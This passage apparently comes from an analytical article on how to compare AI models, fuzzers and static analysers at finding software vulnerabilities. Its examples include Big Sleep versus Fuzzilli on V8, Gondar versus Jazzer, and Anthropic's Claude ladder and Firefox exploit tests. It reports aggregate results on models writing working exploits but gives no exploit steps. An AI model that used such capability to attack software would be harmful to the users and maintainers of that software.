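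One of the two biases of a pool is that it leaves out bugs missed by every arm, which makes every arm's recall too high. Endor Labs reduced this by adding bugs from manual review, but its reviewers will have missed some too. If the eight projects contained 600 bugs, the tool's recall would be 32% rather than 43.5%.

A second bias can lower the scores of any model or tool that did not help to build the pool. Suppose a new model reports 100 real bugs, of which 60 are in the pool and 40 are new. Scored against the pool of 440, its recall is 14%, and its precision is 60% because the 40 new bugs count as false positives. If someone checks those 40 and adds them, the pool grows to 480. The new model's recall rises to 21% and its precision to 100%, while the recall of Endor Labs' tool falls from 43.5% to 40%. Johnson and Durieux had no access to models as strong as Claude Mythos Preview, so a later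 test of such a model would have to check its new findings and add the real bugs to the pool.

Even an arm that did take part can gain from having its unique finds on the list. A tester can check for this by scoring each arm only on bugs that at least one other arm found. Scored this way, Endor Labs' tool found 129 of about 380 bugs (34%) and Claude found about 56 of 420 (13%), assuming that the manual review had not already found any of the unique finds. The tool's lead over Claude is as large as before, so it does not come from how the list was built. It could still come from the prompt the models received, which the company does not give.

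### Why the models' recall ranges from 13% to 72%

Semgrep's later benchmark, *3.5x more true positives* (2026), shows how much a prompt can matter. It compares the company's new product, Semgrep Multimodal, with other ways of using a model on open-source projects whose vulnerabilities Semgrep's researchers had identified. Multimodal uses static analysis to list the places where a program receives requests or does something risky, then gives them to the model one at a time.

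| Arm | Precision | Recall | Cost per real finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Multimodal (Claude Opus 4.8) | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with a detailed prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 |
| Claude Security, Anthropic's own harness (Opus 4.8) | 63.6% | 12.2% | $72.55 |
| GPT-5.5 with a detailed prompt | 68.8% | 9.2% | $0.68 |

In earlier runs of this benchmark, Semgrep's product found seven to eight times as many real bugs as the model alone. Semgrep reported that this lead fell to 3.5 times after it improved the prompt, which roughly doubled the models' recall. A better prompt could also shrink Endor Labs' lead of 2.6 times. Semgrep did not test its ordinary analyser separately, so the benchmark does not show how much the model adds to the rules that its customers already run.

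Kolega.Dev, Endor Labs and Semgrep each came first in their own test, on the score they chose to emphasise. Each also chose the code, decided which bugs were real and set up its rivals. The results for Claude models, which none of the three companies makes, are more informative. They differ enormously between tests:

| Test | Claude model | Its recall | Recall of a static analyser |
|---|---|---|---|
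| Li and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | CodeQL, 14% |
| Pellew and Raza | Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | Semgrep, 18% |
| Johnson and Durieux | Opus 4.7 | about 17% | CodeQL, 21% |
| Semgrep | Opus 4.8 | 13% | none tested |

The newest models have the lowest recall, so the difference in recall must come mainly from the tests. In Endor Labs' test, CodeQL has a slightly higher recall than Claude, although CodeQL was scored only on the languages it supports.

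The amount of code a model has to search explains part of this. The applications in *RealVuln* average fewer than 800 lines, so a model can read all of them. Johnson and Durieux found that Claude and Codex examined less than 10% of the security-relevant code in a large Java program. Semgrep reports that models working alone overlook up to 90% of the places where a web application accepts requests. Semgrep and the company behind Johnson and Durieux's study both sell a remedy for this problem, but Li and colleagues, who do not, also found that the bugs their agents missed tended to be in longer files. Those agents were told which type of bug to look for, which made their task easier.

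A low recall on a large project may therefore mean that the model never opened the right file. One cheaper remedy than a new product is to give each copy of the model a different file to start from, as the harness that Carlini and colleagues used for Mythos Preview does. Neither company lists this setup among those it tested. Until someone tests it on the same code, the companies' results show that a model needs help deciding where to look, but not that it needs their products.

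### Judging a finding when nothing crashes

One bug in Endor Labs' pool is in Shopizer, an online shop system. The code that deletes a product image does not check who owns the image, so one merchant can delete another's. The program doesn't crash, and no sanitizer would report anything. Recognising the bug requires knowing that merchants are not supposed to delete each other's images.

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes rules that every program should follow, such as staying within its own memory, from rules specific to one program, such as allowing each voter only one vote. An automatic oracle can check the universal rules in any program. It can check a program-specific rule only after someone has written it down, and developers often haven't.

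Reading the code is not always enough to tell whether a reported vulnerability is real. In Semgrep's 2025 test, many reports that users could reach other people's data looked correct at first and often came with a believable fix. Semgrep's researchers had to test most of these reports on the running application, which considerably lowered the share they accepted. A comparison based on reading alone would probably overstate precision for this type of bug, especially for models that write persuasive explanations.

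Another approach is to write down the missing rule and test it. A property-based test checks a rule that should always hold, such as that a sorting function returns its items in order, by running the code on many inputs. Anthropic has built an agent that uses these tests to look for bugs in Python code. Microsoft's *DeepTest* (2026) describes a tool that infers a program's intended behaviour from the program itself and writes tests for it. Microsoft acknowledges that a test can also fail because the tool inferred the wrong rule, so someone who knows what the program is for still has to decide whether the failure is a bug.

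Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. The simplest way worked best. This seems to conflict with the view of Semgrep and Endor Labs that results depend mostly on the software around the model. Each company's result suits its business, since Anthropic sells models and the other two sell the software around them.

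The researchers at Anthropic looked for both past and new logic bugs. Past bugs are useful in a comparison because the developers confirmed that the behaviour was wrong by fixing it. Testers therefore don't have to judge whether the bug is real, but they must still decide whether a finding describes it. A model may also have seen the fix in training.

People have to judge whether newly reported logic bugs are real, and their judgements can also be biased. Endor Labs and Semgrep both used their own researchers as judges, and neither reports hiding from them which tool had produced a finding. It is often hard to decide whether a missing check is a vulnerability or a harmless design choice. If the judges even slightly favour their employer's product in such cases, they raise its precision and also add its findings to the list of bugs used to score every other system.

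## AI agents and fuzzers: Chrome's JavaScript engine and a Java benchmark

Testers have much less to judge when every bug report includes a test that crashes the program or triggers an automatic check. Fuzzers routinely produce such tests, and developers can require an AI agent to write them. Project Zero, Google's security research team, could therefore compare an agent with a fuzzer using ordinary bug reports. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) counted the bugs each had found in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code from websites.

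### Six months of new code in V8

Fuzzilli is a fuzzer for JavaScript engines such as V8. According to slides from the 2023 HITCON security conference, it builds small programs in its own simplified language, translates them into JavaScript and keeps those that reach new code in the engine. Almost every program it tries is one change away from one it has kept, so it has trouble reaching a bug that needs a very different program.

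Big Sleep, an AI agent, reviews the latest changes to V8 once a day and writes a test for any bug it finds. Both tools send their results to ClusterFuzz, a Google system that sorts crashes and files reports in Chrome's bug tracker. Google uses both tools, so it has less reason to favour one than a company comparing its own product with a rival's.

Both tools searched the same new code, and their reports went through the same system, but they did not have equal budgets. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually starts on a change within a few hours. Groß does not compare costs because Google had not tuned either system for the lowest cost per bug, and had done some work to make ClusterFuzz efficient but nothing similar for Big Sleep. The comparison shows which tool found more as Google ran them, but not which would find more for the same money.

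Even the question of which found more, from April to September 2026, has a different answer depending on the count:

| What is counted | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities after removing duplicates and unactionable reports | 45 | 37 |

Big Sleep's lead in total reports comes partly from configuration and integration faults, many of which it found in its early months. In one, V8's mechanism for blocking unsafe settings did not work properly. These faults are real, but they have little effect on users' security. Most of them are not labelled as vulnerabilities, and Fuzzilli is well ahead when only reports with that label are counted.

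Fuzzilli's lead is also misleading because one bug can generate several reports. On May 11, ClusterFuzz filed a report from Fuzzilli and closed it later that day, when the test stopped failing. Groß thinks the report was probably a duplicate of another one, and that the same fix resolved both. ClusterFuzz had not recognised the duplicate because the two crashes looked slightly different. The report counts towards the 178 even though no developer dealt with it.

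Groß therefore counted only "actionable" reports, meaning those that the tracker did not mark as duplicates or intended behaviour and that at least one V8 fix referred to. This rule removed 79% of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports and 53% of Big Sleep's. These percentages are not the shares of reports that were false alarms, because the rule also excludes repeat reports of real bugs and recent bugs that developers had not yet fixed.

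### Why the bug tracker understates overlap

Groß calls 45 bugs against 37 roughly a tie. For a team deciding whether to run both tools, the overlap between those bugs matters more. Groß reports an overlap of 25% in the bug tracker. Separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 estimated that the overlap in what the tools could in principle find was roughly 60%. Both figures are far above the 4% overlap between fuzzers and static analysers on Magma.

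The tracker understates the overlap because developers fix bugs. Once they have fixed a bug that Fuzzilli reported, Big Sleep can't find it, even if it would have done so the next day. Developers also fix bugs that others find. Google built another harness for finding vulnerabilities with its Gemini models in early 2026, and outside researchers look for bugs in V8.

A day can decide who gets the credit. Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, describe an agent called AFuzz that they ran on V8 between February and April. V8's own fuzzers had reported one of its bugs a day earlier. (A V8 developer still thanked them for the report, because the fuzzers had not explained what was going wrong. No count of bugs would show this benefit.)

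The rule for actionable reports may hide more of the overlap. If the tracker marks the later report of a bug as a duplicate, and both tools found it, the bug counts only for the tool that reported it first. In that case, one or both tools found more vulnerabilities than the 45 and 37 in the table.

Overlap can also be low by chance. AFuzz starts each search from a past bug and looks for similar mistakes elsewhere. Park and Yun took 21 past bugs that had led to new ones and repeated each search five times. Their best setup found the new bug again in only 32 of the 105 repeats, or 30%. If every bug has a 30% chance of turning up in each run, two runs of the same agent will share only about 18% of the bugs that either finds. (They will share more if some bugs are easier than others.)

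An overlap of 25% is therefore not enough to show that Big Sleep and Fuzzilli are good at different things. Big Sleep may get only one try at each change to V8, and a second try might find some of the bugs that only Fuzzilli reported. The experiments are better evidence, because they tested what the tools could find rather than what they reported first. The overlap was higher in the experiments, but only one tool could find a substantial share of the bugs, and Groß recommends that software makers use both fuzzers and AI agents.

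AFuzz gives examples of bugs that agents are well suited to finding. In 2025, Big Sleep found that one of V8's compilers stored a number in a space too small for it. AFuzz started from that report and found the same mistake in a different compiler. The test for the original bug is a JavaScript program and the test for the new one is in WebAssembly, so a fuzzer making small changes to the first test would be very unlikely to produce the second.

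AFuzz also found bugs that don't cause crashes. For example, V8 rounded some numbers incorrectly on two less common types of processor. An agent can detect this by comparing the result with what the JavaScript standard requires.

Park and Yun also ran Fuzzilli on V8 for 72 hours. It reached 18% of the code and found no bugs, while AFuzz ran for about a month and found 40, including three duplicates. This is a weak comparison, because Google's machines had been fuzzing the same code for years. On newly added code, Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities in six months. AFuzz's total also includes many bugs with little effect on security. By the time of the paper, Google had paid rewards for four of the 40.

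### Estimating how many bugs both tools missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch have marks. The same method, called capture-recapture, gives a rough estimate of the number of bugs in a program, including those both tools missed.

Let *n*₁ be the number of bugs that Big Sleep found, *n*₂ the number that Fuzzilli found, *m* the number that both found and *N* the total number present. If the tools find bugs independently of each other, Big Sleep should find about the same share of Fuzzilli's bugs as of all bugs:

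*m* ÷ *n*₂ = *n*₁ ÷ *N*, so *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

One tool found 45 bugs and the other found 37, so the only missing number is *m*, the number that both found. If overlap means the number of bugs found by both tools divided by the number found by either, then an overlap of 25% puts *m* at about 16, because 16 ÷ (45 + 37 − 16) is close to a quarter. An overlap of 60% puts *m* at about 31.

| | If overlap is 25% | If overlap is 60% |
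|---|---|---|
| Found by both tools (*m*) | 16 | 31 |
| Found by either tool | 66 | 51 |
| Gain from adding Big Sleep to Fuzzilli | 29 | 14 |
| Gain from adding Fuzzilli to Big Sleep | 21 | 6 |
| Estimated total (*N*) | 104 | 54 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 38 | 3 |

The right-hand column is only an illustration, because the 60% comes from a different set of bugs, but it shows how much the results depend on the overlap between the tools. In that column, adding Big Sleep to Fuzzilli increases the number of bugs found by 38% instead of 78%, and the estimated number of bugs that both tools missed is three instead of 38.

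Big Sleep found 29 bugs that Fuzzilli missed, Fuzzilli found 21 that Big Sleep missed, and both tools found another 16. If each of the 50 bugs found by only one tool had been equally likely to be found by either, the split would be at least this uneven about one time in three, so Big Sleep's lead could easily be luck.

The result also depends on the definition of overlap, which Groß's summary of the comparison doesn't give. If 25% were the share of Fuzzilli's bugs that Big Sleep also found, *m* would be about nine and the estimated total about 180.

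Capture-recapture assumes that both tools search the same set of bugs. Fixes break this assumption, because once a bug found by one tool is fixed, the other tool can't find it. This makes *m* too small and *N* too large, so the estimate of 104 is probably too high.

The method also assumes that the tools find bugs independently, but tools often find the same easy bugs. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, 40 of them easy and 60 hard, and each tool finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each tool then finds 38 bugs. About 26 bugs are found by both, nearly all of them easy, which is an overlap of 53%. The formula gives a total of about 55 bugs, which is 45 too low. The estimate in the right-hand column above that only three bugs remain could be too low for the same reason.

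The opposite error occurs when the tools are good at finding different bugs. Suppose that each tool finds 60% of the 50 bugs that suit it and 10% of the 50 that suit the other. Each finds 35 bugs, but only about six are found by both, so the formula gives a total of about 204 instead of 100. Big Sleep and Fuzzilli are probably both better at finding easy bugs but differ in other ways, so it is hard to say which error is larger.

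### Gondar and Jazzer on 54 known Java bugs

In *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*, Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their own system, Gondar, against Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java. Unlike the V8 comparison, this test used Java programs with a list of known bugs, and it compared two arms that cost almost the same. An early version of Gondar helped Team Atlanta win the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA for systems that find and fix bugs automatically.

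Java prevents most memory errors, so the vulnerabilities in this test occur where a program passes outside input to a sensitive operation, such as opening a file or running a system command. The test includes 54 vulnerabilities in 22 open-source projects. The researchers took 19 from public records and 20 from the competition, and planted the other 15. Jazzer monitors these sensitive operations and reports when an input misuses one, so its checks can determine whether an input triggers a vulnerability in every arm of the experiment.

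Gondar adds AI agents to Jazzer. It first uses CodeQL to list sensitive operations in the code, and there were 8,262 in the benchmark. It then discards those that look harmless or unreachable, partly using a language model. With GPT-5, 383 remained, including 52 of the 54 vulnerable ones. CodeQL's standard rules flagged only 14 of the 54. One agent writes inputs meant to reach each remaining operation, and another modifies inputs that reach it, trying to set off Jazzer's alarm. Jazzer runs throughout and exchanges inputs with both agents.

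The costs below cover computing and model fees for the whole benchmark, but not the engineers' time. A bug counts as found only if the arm set off the alarm.

| Arm | Bugs found | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 3 processor cores for 12 hours per target | 8 of 54 | $98 |
| Jazzer, 50 cores for 24 hours per target | 8 of 54 | $3,264 |
| Simple agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, told where each bug is | 16 of 54 | $117 |
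| Gondar with GPT-OSS-120B | 29 of 54 | $148 |
| Gondar with GLM-5 | 35 of 54 | $392 |
| Gondar with GPT-5 | 37 of 54 | $2,429 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 of 54 | $3,051 |

At a cost of just over $3,000, Gondar found 41 bugs and Jazzer found eight. Jazzer had 33 times as much computing time as in a smaller run, but it reached only three more of the vulnerable operations and triggered no more bugs. On half of the targets, it reached 95% of its final code coverage within 15 minutes. A sensible user would not spend $3,264 on Jazzer for so little gain, so the comparison at low cost is more informative. Gondar with GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download, found 29 bugs for $50 more than the smaller Jazzer run cost.

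Jazzer did badly mainly because its random changes tend to break complicated inputs, such as archives or XML files, so the program rejects them before they reach the vulnerable code. Gondar found 21 of the 25 bugs whose location Jazzer never reached even in the large run, and 17 of those 21 required such inputs. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, an informal account of the same test, attributes Jazzer's limits to its lack of understanding of the code rather than a lack of computing power.

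Fuzzilli has much less trouble with formats, because it builds its tests from parts of JavaScript programs. This may be why it kept pace with an agent on V8 while Jazzer fell so far behind on Java. An engineer could adapt Jazzer to a particular file format, and spending part of the $3,264 on that would have made a stronger baseline. The researchers did test a version of Jazzer that steers towards the known location of each bug, and it found 12 of them. The result therefore shows that Gondar beats a general-purpose fuzzer with its usual settings, but not that it would beat every fuzzer a skilled team could build.

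The benchmark may also favour Gondar, since it covers only the 12 types of vulnerability that Gondar supports. The models might have seen public descriptions of some of the bugs, but 32 of the 54 were either planted or still unpublished at the training cutoffs of most of the models. The simple agent's score of 16 also suggests that memory alone was not enough. Fleischer and colleagues report one count for each setup, with no range from repeated runs, so small differences, such as 41 against 37, may be due to chance.

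Because this benchmark is known to contain 54 bugs, it can also be used to check capture-recapture. Fleischer and colleagues report that Gondar found 35 of the 46 bugs that Jazzer missed. If Gondar's best setup found all 35, then six of its 41 bugs were among the eight that Jazzer found, and the formula gives 41 × 8 ÷ 6, or about 55. This is close to the true total, but only by luck. If other setups contributed to the 35, the overlap could be as high as eight. The estimate would then be 41, implying that no bugs were left to find when there were 13. Jazzer is also part of Gondar, so the two are not independent, although the formula assumes they are.

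### Equal money, equal tasks and equal information

Testers can compare systems on equal budgets or on equal numbers of tasks, and the choice can change which system does better. Park and Yun compared two designs for AFuzz, both using Claude Opus 4.6. One divides the work among four specialised agents, and the other gives it all to one agent.

| Design | 100 past bugs to start from | $1,000 to spend |
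|---|---|---|
| Four specialised agents | 9 new bugs, for $2,846 | 3 new bugs, from 39 past bugs |
| One agent | 8 new bugs, for $1,189 | 8 new bugs, from 82 past bugs |

The four agents find slightly more when both designs start from the same past bugs, but they cost more than twice as much. On the same budget, the single agent works through twice as many past bugs and finds more. These are single runs with small counts, so the difference between nine and eight isn't meaningful, but the difference in cost is large enough to matter to anyone with a limited budget. A company that must review a fixed number of code changes each day might still prefer the more expensive design if repeated tests confirmed that it finds more per change.

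A spending limit also affects the cost per bug. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzingBrain V2*, tested their own system on 40 known bugs in C and C++ programs from the AI Cyber Challenge. They allowed it 120 minutes and $150 for each task on a recent code change, and 240 minutes and $400 for each task on a whole program. The system found 36 of the bugs and spent $1,786 in total, including more than $900 on searching for the four it never found. Lower limits would have made the cost per bug much lower, but the system would have missed a few bugs that took a long time to find.

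A fair comparison requires equal information as well as equal limits. Sheng and colleagues' system found 36 bugs, compared with 29 for Team Atlanta, the competition's winner. But the researchers told their system which fuzzing entry point and sanitizer would reveal each bug, while the competing teams had to try many combinations. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 is a fairer comparison because it received the same information. It found 26 bugs, with a person guiding it for up to two hours per task.

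### Removing one part at a time

Gondar and FuzzingBrain V2 both combine agents with fuzzers, so comparing them with a fuzzer alone can't show which part caused the improvement. To find out, their developers removed parts and reran the systems on the same bugs.

With GPT-5, the full Gondar system reached 42 of the 54 vulnerable operations and triggered 37 bugs. It reached only 29 operations without the agent that writes inputs to reach them, and triggered only 18 bugs without the agent that tries to set off the alarm. The full system also found seven bugs that neither Jazzer nor the agents found alone. In Apache ZooKeeper, a tool for coordinating servers, an agent wrote files that were almost right, and Jazzer's random changes to them set off the alarm.

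Running Jazzer again is unlikely to explain these seven bugs, since far more computing time had not helped it. They suggest that a team can gain more by letting an agent and a fuzzer exchange inputs than by running them separately and combining the results. The V8 comparison counts each tool's reports separately, so it could not detect such a gain.

FuzzingBrain V2 uses two fuzzers, which both start from inputs written by a language model. One runs in the background and searches broadly, while the other focuses on places the agents flag as suspicious. Removing the focused fuzzer reduced the bugs found from 36 to 19. Removing the background fuzzer reduced them only to 35, but the average time per successful find rose from 12 to 24 minutes for code changes and from 18 to 31 minutes for whole programs.

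Yet the background fuzzer found 21 of the full system's 36 bugs. Without the fuzzer, the system still found almost as many bugs in total, but more slowly. Counting the bugs a tool finds first can therefore greatly exaggerate how many it adds. The same could be true of the bugs that only Fuzzilli or only Big Sleep reported in V8. To measure what either tool adds, Google would have to run both on the same version of the code and fix nothing until both had finished.

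## Successive Claude models on the same open-source projects

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 fuzzing entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects from Google's OSS-Fuzz service. This is close to a paired comparison, in which every model attempts the same tasks, so no model can do better merely because it had easier projects. However, Anthropic repeats the test as new models appear and does not say whether it used the same version of the code each time.

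### Five steps of severity

The test uses a five-step scale to grade the worst crash a model can produce from each entry point. Step 1 is a basic crash, and step 5 is full control over what the program does next, which is often enough for an attacker to take it over.

| Worst crash | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 and 2 | 150 to 175 at step 1, about 100 at step 2 | 595 |
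| Steps 3 and 4 | 1, at step 3 | A handful |
| Step 5 | 0 | 10 |

At the bottom of the ladder, Mythos Preview produced a little over twice as many crashes as either older model. At the top, the number rose from none to ten. (Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* reported that the older models had each reached step 5 once, but Anthropic's figure is one crash at step 3.)

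The twofold gain assumes that each entry point counts only once, at its highest step. This is probably correct, because the test grades only the worst crash, and Mythos Preview's results on a later version of the test add up to 100% only if no entry point appears at two steps. If the older models' 150 to 175 crashes at step 1 already included the 100 at step 2, and the 595 contained no such double counting, the gain would be three- to fourfold.

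Neither gain is likely to be luck. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally good at reaching step 5, the chance of all ten successes coming from the same model would be about 1 in 500. This assumes the ten targets are independent, which may not be quite right if some share code.

The lower steps of the ladder are better evidence of how good a model is at finding bugs, because a model can reach step 1 just by finding a bug and triggering it. To reach step 5, it must also work out how an attacker could use the bug, and the bug must be one that allows this. The twofold gain at the lower steps is much smaller than the gain in Firefox, where Anthropic reports a more than tenfold rise in bugs fixed between the same two generations, but the Firefox figure doesn't control for effort.

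### What the totals leave out

Carlini and colleagues do not publish a list of the entry points at which each model succeeded, so the overlap between the models is unknown. Mythos Preview produced crashes from about 610 entry points, and each older model from roughly 250 to 275. If Mythos Preview succeeded everywhere that Opus 4.6 did, running it after Opus 4.6 would add crashes from about 350 entry points. If the two models succeeded at entirely different entry points, it would add all 610, and dropping Opus 4.6 would lose about 260. The actual overlap is probably much closer to the first case.

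The number of distinct bugs is also missing. Each project has about seven entry points, and a single bug in a function that reads image headers could cause a crash from every entry point that opens an image. Mythos Preview's lead in distinct bugs could therefore be smaller than its lead in crashes if its crashes came from the same bugs more often than the older models' crashes did, or larger if they did so less often.

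Good and bad luck mostly cancel out across 7,000 entry points, so a second run of Mythos Preview would probably produce a fairly similar total. But it could succeed at a noticeably different set of entry points, so a table based on single runs would probably understate the overlap between the models.

Each model had the same number of attempts, but Anthropic does not report how much text each one read and wrote or what the runs cost, so their budgets may have differed. Some of Mythos Preview's lead might disappear if the older models were given two or three attempts on the budget it used for one.

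The test also doesn't include a fuzzer for comparison, so it shows how much one Claude model improved on another but not how much either improved on further fuzzing. Adding a fuzzer would have been unusually easy, because the entry points were written for fuzzers and the setup was already done. It would probably have found little in a short run, since OSS-Fuzz had already been fuzzing these projects, in some cases for years.

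### Two bugs behind most of 181 exploits

The same post describes a second test, which compared how well Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview write exploits, which are working attacks that use a bug. The test used bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine and that Mozilla then fixed in Firefox 148. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times. The test ran the engine without the browser's sandbox and other defences, so these exploits alone would not have been enough to attack someone using Firefox.

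Anthropic describes the test in the system card for Mythos Preview, its report on testing the model. The model makes five attempts from each of 50 categories of crash, all found by Opus 4.6, for a total of 250. To succeed fully, it must copy a secret that it should not be able to reach. This is easy to check automatically, which matters because Anthropic both built the models and runs the test.

The instructions gave each attempt a category to start from, but the model could look through the other crashes and choose a more promising one. Almost every successful attempt ended up using the same two bugs. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without them. The card shows the results as charts, and *Firefox 147*, a web page that summarises this part of the card, gives the percentages:

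| Model | Full exploits, all bugs | Full exploits, two bugs removed | At least partial success, all bugs | At least partial success, two bugs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 12.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | about 0% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 4.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |

Without the two easiest bugs, Mythos Preview's full successes fell from 181 to 11, assuming Anthropic again made 250 attempts. The model still made partial progress as often as before, but its ability to finish an exploit depended almost entirely on those two bugs.

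Attempts on the same bug are not independent evidence, because whatever makes the bug easy to exploit helps every attempt. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview many people in a few villages. If a test makes *n* attempts in total and *m* on each bug, and the results of attempts on the same bug have a correlation of *ρ*, the attempts are worth only this many independent ones:

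*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Suppose that the 250 attempts were really 125 on each of two bugs. With a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about 19 independent attempts. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth four. (Nobody has published the real correlation.)

The 250 attempts are good evidence of how reliably Mythos Preview can exploit these particular bugs, but the number of different bugs matters more for predicting how it would do on another browser. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and unreliably. This is still an improvement, but a much smaller one than 181 against two, and it rests on very few bugs.

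Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two easiest bugs. After reading a few of its attempts, Anthropic suspects that the model had recognised those two bugs as the best candidates, spent its effort on them and failed. Without them, it explored the other bugs more thoroughly and got further. A score on this test therefore depends on which bugs a model tries as well as how well it exploits them.

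The difference could also be partly chance. In a new run of the original test that Anthropic reported in May 2026, Sonnet 4.6's partial successes rose from 4.4% to 8.8%, while Mythos Preview's full successes fell only slightly, from 72.4% to 70.8%. A gap of four or five points on this test is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between models, but the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is far too large to be run-to-run variation.

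### Remembered bugs and new bugs

The Firefox test uses bugs that are now public, so a model's training data may include descriptions of them. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit a different set of known bugs, in the Linux kernel, it referred in a few cases to explanations that other people had already published. A model can use such an explanation from its training data to exploit a known bug even if it couldn't exploit an unfamiliar one.

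This problem remains even when two models are tested on the same bugs, because the newer model has usually been trained on more recent text and may have seen reports and fixes that appeared too late for its predecessor. Memory then raises the newer model's score more than the older one's, and the difference looks like an increase in skill.

The problem affects CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in open-source projects. A model receives a short description of each vulnerability and has to trigger it. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% on the first try, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. If Mythos Preview had remembered the answers to 8% of the tasks, all of which Opus 4.6 failed, memory would account for half of its 16-point lead. There is no evidence that the share was this high, but the scores alone are not enough to rule it out.

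Carlini and colleagues turned to previously unknown bugs for this reason. A model can't have memorised a bug that nobody had reported when it was trained. The ladder test has much the same advantage because it uses fully patched versions of the projects. Some of the remaining bugs may have been described in public reports that developers had not acted on, but such bugs probably account for few of the 595 crashes.

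The disadvantage of testing models on new bugs is that nobody knows what share of the existing bugs they find (their recall). In the ladder test, Mythos Preview produced a crash from about 9% of the entry points, but the other 91% could contain thousands of bugs or almost none.

### Later models on the same tests

From May 2026, Anthropic's system cards report a smaller version of the ladder test, with about 830 entry points in 228 projects. For each one, Anthropic already knew of an input that causes a crash, but the model gets no clues. Anthropic calls the smaller set more challenging, yet Mythos Preview produced a crash from 77% of its entry points, compared with about 9% of the original 7,000.

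The table combines results from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 with results from its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. Opus and Mythos are separate lines of models, so the table lists the models within each line in order of release. All results are for models without the safeguards that block dangerous requests.

| Model | Ladder test: any crash | Ladder test: step 5 | Firefox 147: full exploits |
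|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Similar to Opus 4.8 | 0 | 1.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 0 | 8.8% |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 | 70.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 88.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 98.0% |

The cards give conflicting results for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's June card for Mythos 5 reports that Opus 4.8 produced a crash from 61.5% of the entry points. Opus 4.8's own card gives 61.5% as the share where it failed, which matches the 38.5% success rate reported for it in Anthropic's July card for Opus 5. The June card probably reports the failure rate as the success rate, which makes Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 look like about 1.3 times instead of about 2 times.

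Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, but not as good at exploiting them. The ladder test supports this, since the two models produced crashes almost equally often, but Mythos 5 reached step 5 at 13 entry points and Opus 5 at four. Anthropic draws the same conclusion from the Firefox test, where Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 90.0%. This is weaker evidence because the Firefox test gives the models the crashes at the start, so partial progress is a stage of exploiting a bug and doesn't require finding one.

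The last four models in the table all produced crashes from between 77% and 80% of the entry points, and differences of that size could easily be chance. Newer models may still be getting better at finding bugs, but this test would miss some of that improvement. When Anthropic reduced the test to entry points with a known crash, it dropped about 6,000 others where a better model might have found the first crash.

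The source of the known crashes also affects the results, but Anthropic does not report it. If most came from earlier runs of Mythos Preview, the test would favour that model and others that find similar bugs, much as a pooled ground truth favours the tools that helped to build it. If they came from fuzzers, the test would measure how well models find the kinds of bug that fuzzers find.

Scores on the Firefox test are now close to the maximum and harder to interpret. Mythos 5.1 produced 245 full exploits in 250 attempts, but its training data runs to June 2026, after Mozilla had fixed the bugs and Anthropic had written about them. The later cards also do not report results for the test without the two easiest bugs. The rise from 70.8% to 98.0% could therefore mean that newer Mythos models can exploit more kinds of bug, or only that they fail less often on the same two.

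Anthropic reports no results for OpenAI's GPT models on either test. The closest comparison is ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8. Models receive the vulnerable code and the fix, and score up to 16 points for progress towards a full exploit. GPT-5.5 averaged 4.4 points, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.8, 9.9 for Mythos Preview and 10.8 for Mythos 5. Every model had a 300-turn limit and used the benchmark's own harness, so Anthropic's choice of harness does not explain the gap.

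As in the Firefox test, though, the models did not have to find the bugs. In an earlier discussion of ExploitBench, Anthropic noted that every model tested could reach or trigger the bugs, but they differed in what they could do next. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that older benchmarks did not show Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 at writing exploits because both models scored near the maximum. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Mythos 5 and also found it ahead of GPT-5.5 on expert-level security tasks. These results show that the Mythos models were better than GPT-5.5 at attacking software, but they do not compare side by side how many new bugs each model can find.

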